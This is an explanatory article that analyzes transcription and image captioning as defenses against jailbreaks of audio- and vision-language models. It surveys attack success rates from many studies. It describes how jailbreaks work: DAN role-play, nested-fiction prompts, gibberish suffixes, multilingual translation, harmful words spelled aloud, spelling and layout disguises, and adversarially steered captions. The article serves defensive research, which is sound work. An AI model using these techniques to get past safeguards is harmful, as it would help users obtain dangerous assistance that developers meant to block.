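# Speech transcription as a defense against audio jailbreaks

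## How a transcript can stand between a speaker and a language model

Many assistants built on language models, the programs behind chatbots, now take spoken requests. Some transcribe the speech and pass only the text to the model. Others give the audio directly to a model trained to process it. Developers train both kinds of model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons, and some people look for jailbreaks, inputs that get the model to help anyway. When a model takes in audio, an attacker can keep the words the same and change the accent, speed or background noise, or make changes to the recording so small that listeners may not notice them.

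One possible defense is to transcribe the speech, discard the recording and give the model only the text. This should remove accent and noise, which a transcript leaves out. Researchers tried something similar with images, replacing a picture with a caption.

### One request, two routes

Suppose someone asks an assistant aloud how to open a neighbor's front door without the key. The microphone turns each second of speech into thousands of numbers.

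In a cascade, that list goes to a speech recognizer, a model that turns spoken audio into written words. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), a paper on shielding private speech from recognizers, describes the usual stages. The recognizer extracts features from the recording, an acoustic model maps them to tokens (words or pieces of words), and a last step joins the tokens into text. The output is a line such as "how do I open my neighbor's front door without the key". A text-only language model receives that line without the recording and answers or refuses as it would if someone had typed it. A speech synthesizer then reads the reply aloud.

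Developers still build assistants this way. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents over phone calls, two of the systems used a Deepgram recognizer, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini as the text model and an ElevenLabs voice.

An audio-language model takes in the recording directly as a list of numbers, which its encoder turns into the internal numbers the rest of the model uses. In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways of doing this. In most such models, the encoder, often one from OpenAI's recognizer Whisper, produces continuous values, and an adapter may align them with the values that represent text. In the rest, the encoder cuts the recording into segments and gives each one an audio token, which is added to the model's ordinary vocabulary. Either way, the language model works on something derived from the sound and doesn't need a transcript, although some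 speech models do write text internally.

The same paper lists the usual complaints about cascades: they add delay because three modules run one after another, they lose everything in the voice except the words, errors accumulate from stage to stage, and conversation is stiffer. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* presents both designs and recommends the chained one for developers who want to inspect the text or run policy checks before the text agent responds.

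### What the sound adds, and what the transcript drops

An early comparison suggested that transcribing speech before it reaches a language model could by itself decide whether the model refused. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) used a synthetic voice to read out 520 harmful instructions, with no manipulation of the audio. A cascade of Whisper and the text model LLaMA-3.1-8B refused 98.08% of them. LLaMA-Omni, an audio-language model with the same encoder and the same underlying language model, refused 11.35% of the spoken instructions but 98.46% of the written ones. The test detected refusals by looking for set phrases, so it counted confused or useless replies as failures to refuse. LLaMA-Omni also scored close to chance on spoken multiple-choice questions, so it probably gave fewer harmful answers than its low refusal rate suggests.

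That gap has since narrowed for plain requests. According to *VoxSafeBench* (2026), leading speech models now refuse harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. The main reason to use a transcript is therefore to defend against manipulated sound. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on 100 harmful requests and reported the attack success rate, the share of requests for which an attack obtains an answer that a judge scores as harmful. The rate was 7.1% for plain synthetic speech and 45.8% for a search over ways of speaking the request (accent, emotion, age, gender, speaking rate and language). Part of that increase comes from the choice of language, which a transcript in the original language would preserve, and part comes from the number of tries.

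A recognizer could undo the rest because it maps many sounds to one sentence. A hoarse voice, a cheerful one and a voice in a train station can all produce the same line about the door, and once they do, the text model has no way to tell them apart. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives the discarded part a formal name. With A for the audio, T for the transcript and Y for the right answer to some task, the acoustic surplus is

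$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y),$$

where I measures how much knowing one thing narrows down the other. For sorting news by topic the surplus is close to zero. For detecting sarcasm it need not be. An audio jailbreak that leaves the words alone has to work through the part of the recording that T omits.

Transcription also discards legitimate evidence. *VoxSafeBench* includes requests that are harmless in wording but risky because of who is speaking or what is happening around them. Audio-language models often miss these cues, but a cascade that passes on only the words cannot detect them at all.

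### A bound on the harm

The argument for transcription fits in one line of probability. Let x′ be the manipulated recording, t the correct transcript of the words in it, and f the recognizer, so that f(x′) is whatever the recognizer writes. A harmful answer can come about in two ways. Either the recognizer writes t and the text model gives a harmful answer to t, or the recognizer writes something else and the text model gives a harmful answer to that. Written out:

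$$P(\text{harm} \mid x') = P(f(x')=t)\,P(\text{harm} \mid t) + P(f(x')\neq t)\,P(\text{harm} \mid f(x')\neq t).$$

No probability exceeds 1, so replacing the first factor of the first term and the last factor of the second by 1 can only make the right-hand side larger:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x') \le P(\text{harm} \mid t) + P(f(x')\neq t).$$

In an invented example, the text model gives a harmful answer to the typed request 2% of the time, and the recognizer mistranscribes the manipulated recording 5% of the time. The chance of a harmful answer is then at most the sum, 7%. If the text model answered a fifth of the wrong transcripts harmfully, the exact figure would be 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 2.9%. The bound holds however strange the sound is, as long as both rates are right for that sound.

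The defense works only if the recognizer transcribes what the speaker said despite the manipulation, the text model refuses the plain request, and no raw audio reaches the model that answers.

Recognizers make mistakes, and attackers can cause them. *Whispering Under the Eaves* distinguishes untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong transcript, from targeted attacks, which must make the recognizer produce a sentence the attacker chose. In both, the altered recording must stay within a set distance of the original. If the hypothetical 5% rises to 60%, the bound rises to 62% and gives little assurance. Even then, an attacker who controls the recognizer can only pass text to the text model, so a cascade is at least as robust as its text model would be against a person who can type anything.

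Ordinary noise is a milder test, and Whisper does well on it. Billa mixed babble from several voices into recordings at the same loudness as the speech. The stronger Whisper cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points of accuracy on tasks that need only the words, while audio-language models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of those tasks. However, nobody had tuned the babble against Whisper, and the tasks were ones like judging whether a film review is positive.

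The kind of recognizer also matters. A general audio-language model is a doubtful choice for transcription because it can obey the speech it is supposed to write down. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested such models on speech that a motor disorder had made hard to understand. When the prompt included clinical information about the speaker, one of the models, Gemma-4-12B, refused about 24% of the time because it took the recorded words as an instruction to itself.

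Even a perfect recognizer gives no protection if the text model answers t. *From Prompt to Perturbation* (2025) reports that a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2-7B gave harmful answers in 30% to 37% of runs when the spoken requests were changed only by adding noise, altering the speed or adding an echo. The most likely explanation is that the text model answers some of these requests even when they are transcribed correctly. The test used 21 requests, and the comparison has no results for the same requests in clean speech, so we can't tell how much of the 30% was due to the changes in the audio. The noise was much fainter than the speech, which suggests that the text model was more responsible than the recognizer, but this is still a guess.

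### Replacing the audio and merely checking it

Many voice systems produce a transcript but don't use it to generate the reply. OpenAI's *Realtime*, the reference for its direct audio interface, describes a model that takes in audio natively while a separate recognizer writes the transcript, which may arrive before or after the reply. The company advises developers to treat this transcript as "a rough guide". OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) shows developers how to have the audio model do its own transcribing, to avoid the errors and inconsistencies common with a separate recognizer. An application can still run a transcript guard, a safety classifier that reads the transcript and can block the request, but the answering model receives the recording either way.

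With a guard of this kind, harm requires that the guard let the request through, so the chance of harm is at most the chance that the guard passes t plus the chance that the recognizer writes something other than t. The guard works only if the system holds the reply back until the guard has finished, and it helps only where the words reveal the request. If the words are harmless and the harm comes from the sound, the guard may read "what's the weather tomorrow" and correctly pass it, and the audio-language model then responds to whatever else is in the recording. In a cascade, the text model would get only the question about the weather. This case is realistic, because Chen, Song and colleagues made jailbreak audio from music, sound effects and harmless speech, partly to get past filters that read text.

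The older literature on attacks against speech recognizers distinguishes preprocessing from detection. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) points out that preprocessing changes the input while detection leaves the perturbation in place, and that either can fail against an attacker who plans for it. Transcription is an extreme form of preprocessing because it discards the entire waveform.

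Feng and colleagues tested VoiceShield, an input guard built on Whisper, in front of their ten models. It cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 0.4% for jailbreaks that state the harmful instruction outright, but only from 45.8% to 44.1% for the search over ways of speaking. It also raised the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses, from 17.1% to 30.7%. VoiceShield uses Whisper to classify speech, so the result does not show how well a guard that reads a good transcript would work. It does show that a check can give little protection when the recording still reaches the model.

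Some newer products combine features of these designs. OpenAI describes GPT-Live as a live model that handles the spoken conversation and delegates reasoning and tool use to a separate backend. Even if that backend receives only text, the live model receives the recording itself, so the bound does not cover the whole system.

### Two measures and their traps

Word error rate, the standard score for a speech recognizer, is the number of words the recognizer substituted, deleted and inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. Transcribing "do not open the door" as "do open the door" deletes one word in five, for a rate of 20%. The rate can exceed 100% when a recognizer writes words nobody said, and *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* uses that threshold to define a hallucination.

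The bound depends on the chance that the whole transcript is correct, which word error rate doesn't measure. The harmful instructions in *VoiceBench* average about 12 words. If a recognizer had a 5% chance of getting each word wrong, independently of the others, it would transcribe a 12-word request correctly only 54% of the time, and the second term of the bound would be 46%. Most such errors are harmless, such as a missing "the", so a useful version of the bound lets t stand for the set of all transcripts that the text model refuses as reliably as the correct one. A transcript missing a "not" may fall outside that set, but word error rate counts both omissions equally.

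Error rates measured on everyday speech may also be too low for unsafe speech. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of unsafe spoken dialogues, found that the error rates of two Whisper models varied with the category of unsafe content, and that the smaller model's rate was in some cases nearly three times the larger one's. The paper attributes this pattern to the difficulty of transcribing the content.

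Attack success rate is the share of answers that a judge marks as harmful. It depends on the judge, which may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated judges on the same answers from two models under one attack and got rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge gave the older model a higher rate than the newer one (4.4% against 1.9%), while another gave it a lower rate (3.5% against 7.7%). Human labels showed almost no difference between the models.

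Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing, which depends on the requests, what the attacker may do, what counts as success and how a paper combines repeated tries. The last of these can outweigh the others. If a system gives a harmful answer on 7% of tries, independently each time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten tries is about 52%. Feng and colleagues' search counts as a success if any version of the request works, but their plain-speech figure involves no such search, so the difference between 7.1% and 45.8% overstates the effect of changing the voice alone. Comparisons across papers are even less reliable. *VoiceBench* looked for refusal phrases in replies to 520 instructions, while *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, in its first experiment, used 50 requests from the same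 collection and a trained classifier. We would learn very little about transcription by comparing a cascade's rate from one with an audio-language model's rate from the other.

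## The precedent in images: replacing a picture with a caption

Vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, have a weakness similar to that of audio-language models. In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured it with VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful typed questions, each paired with a harmless picture that isn't needed to answer it. With the picture attached, four of the five models they tested gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time. Without it, all five came close to 100%. They hypothesize that image data shifts the model's internal numbers away from the range in which the underlying text model learned to refuse. Their remedy, named ECSO after the paper's title, replaces the picture with a caption.

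### How ECSO works

ECSO uses a single model, F, for every step and requires no extra training. With v for the picture and x for the typed question, the steps are:

1. The model answers as usual, from the picture and the question: $\tilde{y} = F(v, x)$.
2. The model receives the picture, the question and its own answer, and a fixed prompt asks whether that answer is harmful. If the model replies "no", the user gets the first answer and the process ends.
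3. If it replies "yes", the model writes a caption, c, of the picture. The prompt includes the question, so that the caption covers what the question is about.
4. The system removes the picture. The model answers x again using only c, with an added instruction to be harmless and ethical.

In one of the paper's examples, the picture shows the words "hack into someone's bank account" and the user asks in text how to carry out the activity shown. The model first complies, then flags its own answer, writes a caption that quotes the phrase, and refuses.

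A cascade transcribes every recording, but ECSO captions a picture only after the model has flagged its own answer. The chance of harm therefore has two parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{first answer harmful, check passes it}) + P(\text{check flags first answer, second answer harmful}).$$

Captioning can't reduce the harmful answers that the check misses. If the first answer is harmful half the time and the check misses a fifth of those answers, at least 10% of the final answers are harmful, however good the captions are. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) used ECSO as a baseline but left out the check and captioned every picture, which made it much closer to a cascade.

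Gou and colleagues tested the check on 1,000 answers, half of them safe, and the five models classified between 86.9% and 96.6% correctly. The test was probably too easy. The unsafe answers were all to questions from safety benchmarks and the safe ones to ordinary training questions, so the models could often tell them apart by topic. Given only the picture and the question, the models still got 61% to 90% right. LLaVA-1.5-7B had also written all 1,000 answers, so the other four models were not judging their own answers.

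### The original results

The main benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, puts the harmful part of a request in the picture and keeps the typed question mostly innocent. Gou and colleagues used eight of its thirteen categories, because the models did badly on the other five even from text alone. GPT-4 judged the answers and people checked its verdicts. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the shares of harmless answers were:

| What the picture contains | Picture given directly | With ECSO |
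|---|---|---|
| A generated scene | 85.0% | 95.4% |
| Written words | 48.1% | 90.3% |
| A generated scene with written words | 48.8% | 86.4% |

The paper prints lower starting averages for the last two rows (31.7% and 32.1%). The values given here are instead the averages of its eight category figures, and they match the gains it reports. With ECSO, the other four models reached 78.5% to 85.3% on scenes with words.

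ECSO had little effect on ordinary tasks. The models wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.6% of their answers to harmless questions, and LLaVA's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, fell from 64.6 to 64.2. But these scores don't show that a caption can replace a picture, since the models still had the picture when they answered nearly all the questions. The wording of the caption mattered when the check wrongly flagged an answer. For a question about the positions of two elephants, a general caption written without the question left the positions out.

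On VLSafe, ECSO raised LLaVA's share of harmless answers by 71.3 points, to 91.8%. The share was still 85.6% when Gou and colleagues kept the picture alongside the caption in the last step, so removing the picture accounts for about 6 of the 71 points. The rest came from some mix of the caption, the second attempt and the instruction to be harmless. Removing the picture mattered more on MM-SafetyBench, where the picture holds the harmful part of the request. But an ordinary cascade has no self-check or second attempt, so we shouldn't expect transcription to match ECSO's gains.

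A later experiment supports this. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent models harmful requests disguised as code or formal logic. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the code version succeeded 83% of the time with or without ECSO, because there was no picture to trigger the defense. With ECSO on, attaching an unrelated picture cut the rate to 10%, and attaching a blank white image cut it to 14%. A caption of a blank image can't reveal a harmful request, so the extra round of checking and answering probably made the difference. Attaching a picture to every request would be a poor defense, though, because it raised this model's refusal rate on benign requests from 11% to 78%.

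### How it has held up

Later tests find smaller gains, especially on newer models. *GuardAlign* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested ECSO on seven models to compare it with its own defense. The table gives the share of unsafe answers without and with ECSO for three of them. FigStep is an attack that writes the harmful instruction into an image. The last column covers images with an adversarial perturbation, a change optimized against a model.

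| Model | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 40.5% → 15.9% | 58.6% → 37.4% | 97.5% → 95.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 29.8% → 25.3% | 45.2% → 38.4% | 70.0% → 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 19.2% → 16.8% | 41.6% → 35.2% | 15.0% → 13.5% |

On MM-SafetyBench, ECSO removed about 60% of LLaVA-1.5's unsafe answers but only about an eighth of Llama's, so the smaller gains on newer models aren't only because those models gave fewer unsafe answers to begin with.

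*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026), which also proposes a competing defense, reports much lower figures. In its tests, ECSO reduced attack success on LLaVA-1.5-7B to about 10% for both FigStep and a perturbed-image attack, compared with 37.4% and 95.0% in *GuardAlign*. Differences in the attacks or the judges could explain some of this, but the gap is too large to treat either paper's number as *the* effect of captioning.

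Two other papers trace ECSO's failures to its second step, in which the model judges whether its own answer is unsafe and the picture should therefore be replaced with a caption. *DefenSee* (2025) found that ECSO had the lowest false refusal rate among the defenses it compared, 3.9% on MiniGPT4 and 3.2% on a LLaVA model, but attacks still succeeded 43.0% and 35.1% of the time. It attributes the successful attacks to ECSO's reliance on the model's judgment of its own answers. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) tested requests whose risk depends on several pictures together and found no improvement from ECSO, again because the models misjudged their answers.

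ECSO helps even less when the attacker can choose how to disguise a request. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried eleven attacks on each harmful request, five in typed text and six in images, and counted a success if any of them worked. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the attacks succeeded for 89% of 100 requests with no defense and 86% with ECSO. On InternVL3-8B, the figures were 94% and 95%. Both differences are within the measurement uncertainty.

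The simplest image attacks have become somewhat less effective. Zhang, Guan and colleagues report that leading commercial models have largely fixed the weakness that let text in images bypass their safeguards. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports that on the newer open model Kimi-VL-A3B, FigStep succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defense and 12.5% with ECSO. ECSO also requires two model calls per request, or four when its check flags a problem.

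### Three ways a caption can fail

A caption may leave out the part of an image that matters. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had models caption 657 images, then had a text-only model answer multiple-choice questions from the captions alone. Strong proprietary models scored 9.2% to 16.4% lower this way than when answering from the images, and open models scored 11% to 32.4% lower. *Read Before You Use* (2026) replaced images with captions in 245 cases where the image had been enough to answer a question. The captions were enough in only 60.8% or 67.3% of cases, depending on the captioning model. One set of captions described a whiteboard calendar but did not mention which dates someone had crossed out.

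Omission can be harmless for safety, since a text model can't carry out an instruction that the caption leaves out. It becomes a problem when the caption drops the evidence that a request is dangerous but keeps enough for a useful answer. *SafeCap* (2026) tries to address this in training by rewarding a caption when a text-only model, working from it, gives an answer that matches the vision-language model's own answer in safety.

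An attacker can also alter an image so that the captioner writes a sentence the attacker chose. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2023) reports success rates of up to 100% with target captions such as a request to reset a password. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), similar attacks on LLaVA had success rates close to 100%, although versions of LLaVA with hardened image encoders suppressed them.

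A separate captioner can also be attacked. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024) attacked a captioner that supplied text to an AI agent and got the captioner to write things no ordinary caption would contain. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) made BLIP, a stand-alone captioner, produce chosen captions 94% to 96% of the time, but the attack had full access to BLIP, which is an older model, and was tested on only 50 images.

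ECSO's question-specific captions may offer some protection here. In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023), altered images ruined LLaVA's general descriptions, but the model still answered most questions about other parts of the scene correctly. Question-specific captions wouldn't help when the attacker targets the thing the question is about.

A caption can be accurate and still pass on text that the attacker put in the picture. In their experiments with decoy images, Zhang and colleagues also tried a picture whose caption would tell the model to comply. The picture raised the success rate against GPT-4o-mini with ECSO from 6% to 24% on 50 disguised requests. With no defense, the rate was 78%. Most of the 12 successes were unfinished code that the judge probably should not have counted, so the true increase is probably smaller.

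### How a transcript differs from a caption

Clear speech has a correct transcript, apart from details such as punctuation, but a picture has no single correct caption. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) describes even a human-written reference caption as just one partial rendering of the image. Because of this difference, researchers can evaluate a speech recognizer by counting its wrong words, but Yang and colleagues needed 33,027 questions to measure how useful their captions were. To apply the previous section's bound to captions, one would first have to decide which descriptions count as correct.

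In ECSO, one model answers, checks and captions, and all three steps take in the altered picture, so a perturbation made against that model could disrupt each of them. A cascade can instead pair a separate recognizer with a text model that has never processed audio, which helps if the perturbation does not transfer to the recognizer. The choice of text model may matter too. Gou and colleagues tried using the original text model for ECSO's last step, in place of the version retrained to work with images. The share of harmless VLSafe answers rose in all four models where they could make the swap, with the largest rise in InternLM-XComposer, from 81.6% to 89.0%. On MM-SafetyBench, three of the four changed by half a point or less.

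A spoken request carries most of its meaning in its words, so a transcript usually loses less of the request than a caption would. The nearest evidence from images is in *Blind, Not Weak*, where Zhang and colleagues copied out the text in pictures and gave it to WildGuard, a safety classifier that reads only text. The copied text kept 79.6% of the original request's content words, and WildGuard blocked 92% of the attacks. When given a paraphrase that kept 25.0% of the words, it blocked 42%. WildGuard also blocked more harmless requests with the copied text (69%) than with the paraphrase (46%). These figures come from printed text, so they don't predict how a speech recognizer would do, but they favor writing down the exact words over describing them.

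## Written jailbreaks read aloud: which ones survive speech recognition

A jailbreak made of words survives transcription if the transcript keeps the speaker's exact words. Many known jailbreaks are pieces of text, and the easiest way to try one on a voice assistant is to have a speech synthesizer read it aloud. In a cascade, a speech recognizer then turns the audio back into text, and the text model receives only what came through both conversions.

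### Five jailbreaks, typed and spoken

Before building their own audio attack, Chen and colleagues tried this with 50 requests from AdvBench, the collection that *VoiceBench* also used. They combined the requests with five published text jailbreaks:

- GCG adds a suffix, found by automated search, that looks like gibberish to a reader.
- DeepInception sets the request inside nested fictional scenes.
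- DAN tells the model to play a character who ignores the rules.
- ICA, short for In-Context Attack, puts examples of harmful questions and answers before the request.
- The multilingual attack translates the request into languages that safety training rarely covers.

They gave the results to four models that accept both text and speech, once as typed text and once in a synthetic voice. FunAudioLLM is a cascade. The other three are audio-language models: Mini-Omni and Qwen2-Audio encode sound as continuous values, and SpeechGPT cuts it into audio tokens. A trained classifier judged the answers. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

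| Model | Input | Plain request | GCG | DeepInception | DAN | ICA | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunAudioLLM (cascade) | Typed | 10 | 49 | 96 | 98 | 68 | 100 |
| | Spoken | 24 | 15 | 92 | 98 | 96 | 82 |
| Mini-Omni | Typed | 2 | 16 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| | Spoken | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Typed | 2 | 8 | 86 | 100 | 14 | 100 |
| | Spoken | 4 | 19 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
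| SpeechGPT | Typed | 40 | 40 | 56 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| | Spoken | 16 | 35 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A prompt counted as successful if any of ten tries worked, so these rates apply to an attacker who keeps trying. If every try had the same independent chance, a rate of 92% would correspond to about 22% per try. Several of the GCG figures are odd percentages, but 50 requests scored this way can produce only multiples of 2%, so those figures must come from a different count.

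### What the cascade stopped and what it let through

On FunAudioLLM, the four jailbreaks written in ordinary language succeeded an average of 90.5% of the time when typed and 92.0% when spoken. Transcription gave no protection overall, because these attacks work through their meaning and a correct transcript preserves it. When spoken, ICA rose from 68% to 96% and the multilingual attack fell from 100% to 82%. Both shifts are too large to be chance with 50 requests, but the experiment doesn't show what caused them. The multilingual attack may have fallen because the recognizer was less accurate in some of the languages.

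GCG dropped from 49% to 15%, below the 24% for plain requests read aloud. Recognition errors may have raised the plain-request figure, and the gap between the two could be chance, but nothing suggests that the suffix was still helping.

Chen and colleagues found that the suffix was lost in two places, the synthesizer and the recognizer. On average, 7% of a suffix consisted of punctuation symbols, which the synthesizer could not pronounce. GCG suffixes also contain strings that aren't words in any language. A synthesizer can make some sound for them, but a recognizer usually transcribes that sound as something other than the original string. When Chen and colleagues transcribed the spoken suffixes with Whisper, as a stand-in for a cascade's recognizer, the word error rate was 49%.

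A reader can still understand an ordinary sentence with a few wrong words, but a GCG suffix has no meaning to recover, because the search selected those particular tokens for their effect on one model. If a suffix had 20 words and each had an independent 49% chance of being transcribed wrongly, the whole suffix would survive about once in 700,000 readings. A partly correct suffix might still have some effect, but the 15% is little evidence of that.

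The same spoken suffixes did somewhat better against the models that don't transcribe than against the cascade. Compared with plain spoken requests, GCG raised the success rate by 1 point on Mini-Omni, 15 on Qwen2-Audio and 19 on SpeechGPT. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the missing recognition step, which lets the odd sounds go straight into the model. That is plausible, but the four systems have different underlying language models and the samples are small.

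GCG's search did not select for words that survive being read aloud, so this result may hold only for the suffixes it happened to find. Chen and colleagues cite other automated attacks that produce readable prompts, which would presumably survive transcription. They also note that a simple perplexity check, which flags text that a language model rates as very improbable, may catch gibberish. A typed chat service could therefore get much of the same protection without any speech.

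### Why the audio-language models only look safer

The three audio-language models had an average attack success rate of 42.7% when the five jailbreaks were given as text and 9.1% when the same prompts were spoken. The whole drop comes from four of the attacks, whose average fell from 48.0% to 5.3%. The fifth, GCG, succeeded slightly more often as speech (24.3%) than as text (21.3%), so the lower overall average doesn't show that these models resist spoken jailbreaks in general.

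Those four take a long time to read aloud, averaging 41 seconds for DeepInception prompts, 56 for DAN, 57 for ICA and 136 for multilingual. The encoders in models like Mini-Omni and Qwen2-Audio have a maximum audio length, which for Whisper is 30 seconds. SpeechGPT has a limit of 512 tokens. A DeepInception prompt takes about 118 tokens as text and about 1,175 as audio, more than twice the limit, and the other three take even more.

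ICA, for example, puts the examples first and the real request last, so a model with a 30-second limit may never receive the request. Chen and colleagues show a case in which Qwen2-Audio answered the harmful question in the example and ignored the real request. The reply was still dangerous, but the judge must have counted it as a failed attack, since ICA scored 0% on this model.

Chen and colleagues conclude that spoken versions of these attacks are "almost ineffective" on audio-language models, but the table has one large exception, DeepInception, which succeeded on Qwen2-Audio for 58% of requests. It is the shortest of the four long attacks, and 30 seconds covers nearly three quarters of it. This is roughly what we would expect if length were the main obstacle.

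Recording length doesn't fully explain the low rates of harmful answers. Mini-Omni rarely gave harmful answers to the typed jailbreaks either (2% to 18%), so processing the full recordings would probably have made little difference. SpeechGPT gave harmful answers to fewer plain requests in speech (16%) than in text (40%), even though those requests are short. Chen and colleagues suggest that SpeechGPT's audio tokens represent synthetic speech poorly. Neither model's low rate comes from a safeguard that recognizes spoken jailbreaks.

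A better test would use jailbreaks that fit within 30 seconds, or models that accept longer recordings. Qwen2-Audio complied with every DAN and multilingual prompt in text, so it could plausibly comply with many of them in speech if it received them whole. Chen and colleagues instead took the weak results as a reason to optimize audio directly against the models.

Length was much less of a problem for the cascade, because a recognizer can process a long recording in pieces and the transcript is compact. The multilingual prompts last more than two minutes as speech but come to only about 500 text tokens. In this experiment, the cascade was far more vulnerable to the four long jailbreaks than the audio-language models were (92.0% against 5.3%), mainly because it could process them. The audio-language models' advantage should shrink as developers extend the models' length limits, and it is a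 poor reason to prefer them for safety.

### Canonical spelling

Speech recognition tends to remove unusual spelling, and the loss of GCG's suffixes is one example. Recognizers such as Whisper learn from recordings paired with ordinary writing, so they tend to write each word in its usual spelling, even when the speaker is reading from a text that spells it strangely.

To put this formally, let s turn written text into sound, with f again as the recognizer. If two spellings, $w_1$ and $w_2$, sound the same when read aloud, then

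$$s(w_1) = s(w_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(s(w_1)) = f(s(w_2)).$$

The text model gets the same input for both spellings. The difference between them disappears when the text becomes sound, before the recognizer runs, so even a mediocre recognizer can't restore it.

Take the word "garden" and some ways of disguising it:

| Written form | What a sensible reader would say | What a recognizer would probably write |
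|---|---|---|
| gArDeN | "garden" | garden |
| garden, with a look-alike Cyrillic letter for the "a" | "garden" | garden |
| garden };= | "garden" | garden |
| gadren | "gad-ren", or "garden" if the reader corrects it | garden, or a word or name that sounds like "gad-ren" |
| g a r d e n | the names of six letters | hard to predict |

The last column gives expectations based on how recognizers work, not measurements. A synthesizer may also misread text that a human would read correctly. It might skip the Cyrillic letter or spell out the odd capitals as initials, so the text model might receive "garden" as "grden" or "G R den". But the original disguise would still be gone, and an attacker who had tuned it against a text model would have to start again.

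Some typed jailbreaks rely on unusual spelling, such as scrambled capitals or substituted characters, which may get past a filter that looks for particular words or a model whose refusal training contained mostly normal spelling. When such a request is read aloud and transcribed, the text model receives it in plain English, so the defense works as well as the model handles such requests in plain English. A guard that checks the transcript also benefits from the normal spelling.

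The same reasoning applies to layout. Typed jailbreaks sometimes use line breaks, brackets or special markers to make part of a message look like an instruction from the developer, and speech has no equivalent for these. A recognizer adds punctuation to suit the sentence, and if a speaker names a symbol, the text model will usually receive the name in words. A recognizer set up for dictation, which converts "open bracket" into "[", would make some of these attacks possible again.

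Canonical spelling also causes problems for honest users, because a case-sensitive password, a product code or a line of program code loses the same details as a disguised word. The protection is useful only in products that accept only speech input. Chen and colleagues list smart speakers, car assistants, telephone systems and some accessibility devices as examples. If an application also has a text box, the attacker can type the odd spelling there.

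### Words spelled out letter by letter

The disguise in the last row of the table can be spoken, because a speaker can say the letters one at a time. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) used spelling aloud against Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time. They simplified 50 AdvBench questions so that each had a single harmful word, then removed that word from the typed question. They supplied the word in an audio clip that spelled it letter by letter, and typed instructions asked the model to put the word together and answer.

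Each question got five attempts, and Yang and colleagues repeated the whole test three times and averaged the results:

| How the harmful word reached the model | Successful attempts | Questions with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| In the plain typed question, with no jailbreak | 0% | 0% |
| As typed letters, with the jailbreak instructions | 10.53% | 27.33% |
| As a word read aloud, with the instructions | 35.87% | 62.67% |
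| As letters spelled aloud, with the instructions | 43.20% | 70.67% |

Spelling the word out instead of reading it aloud added only 8 points by question, or four questions out of 50. Moving the letters from text to audio added much more, from 27.33% to 70.67%.

That comparison gives a rough idea of how well a cascade would work, although Yang and colleagues didn't test one. If a recognizer transcribed the six letters of "garden" correctly, the text model would face roughly the same task as Gemini did with typed letters. By this estimate, transcription would remove about three fifths of the successes, but the attack would still work on more than a quarter of the questions. The estimate is rough because Gemini is not a text-only model, and the cascade's text model might be much better or worse than Gemini at noticing what the letters spell.

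The attack also split the request into two parts. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues had a synthetic voice read out 350 complete harmful questions, with only a short typed instruction. Gemini gave a harmful answer to fewer than 2% of them in five attempts. The voice alone therefore had little effect on this model, and the attack seems to have depended on both the typed instructions and the separation of the harmful word from the rest of the question. A cascade puts all the parts back into one text. The text model, or a guard in front of it, is then more likely to recognize the whole request, if it can read the spelled word.

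The attack appears to have become less effective. In *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a method they call "Speech Insertion", which they credit to the 2024 paper, on 246 samples from an existing benchmark. It succeeded on 13.41% of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.94% with Qwen3-Omni and 23.17% with the older Qwen2.5-Omni. The questions differ from the 2024 ones, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier 70.67%. If each sample got a single attempt, the closer comparison is the earlier 43.20%. Even so, the drop is large enough to suggest that newer models resist the attack better.

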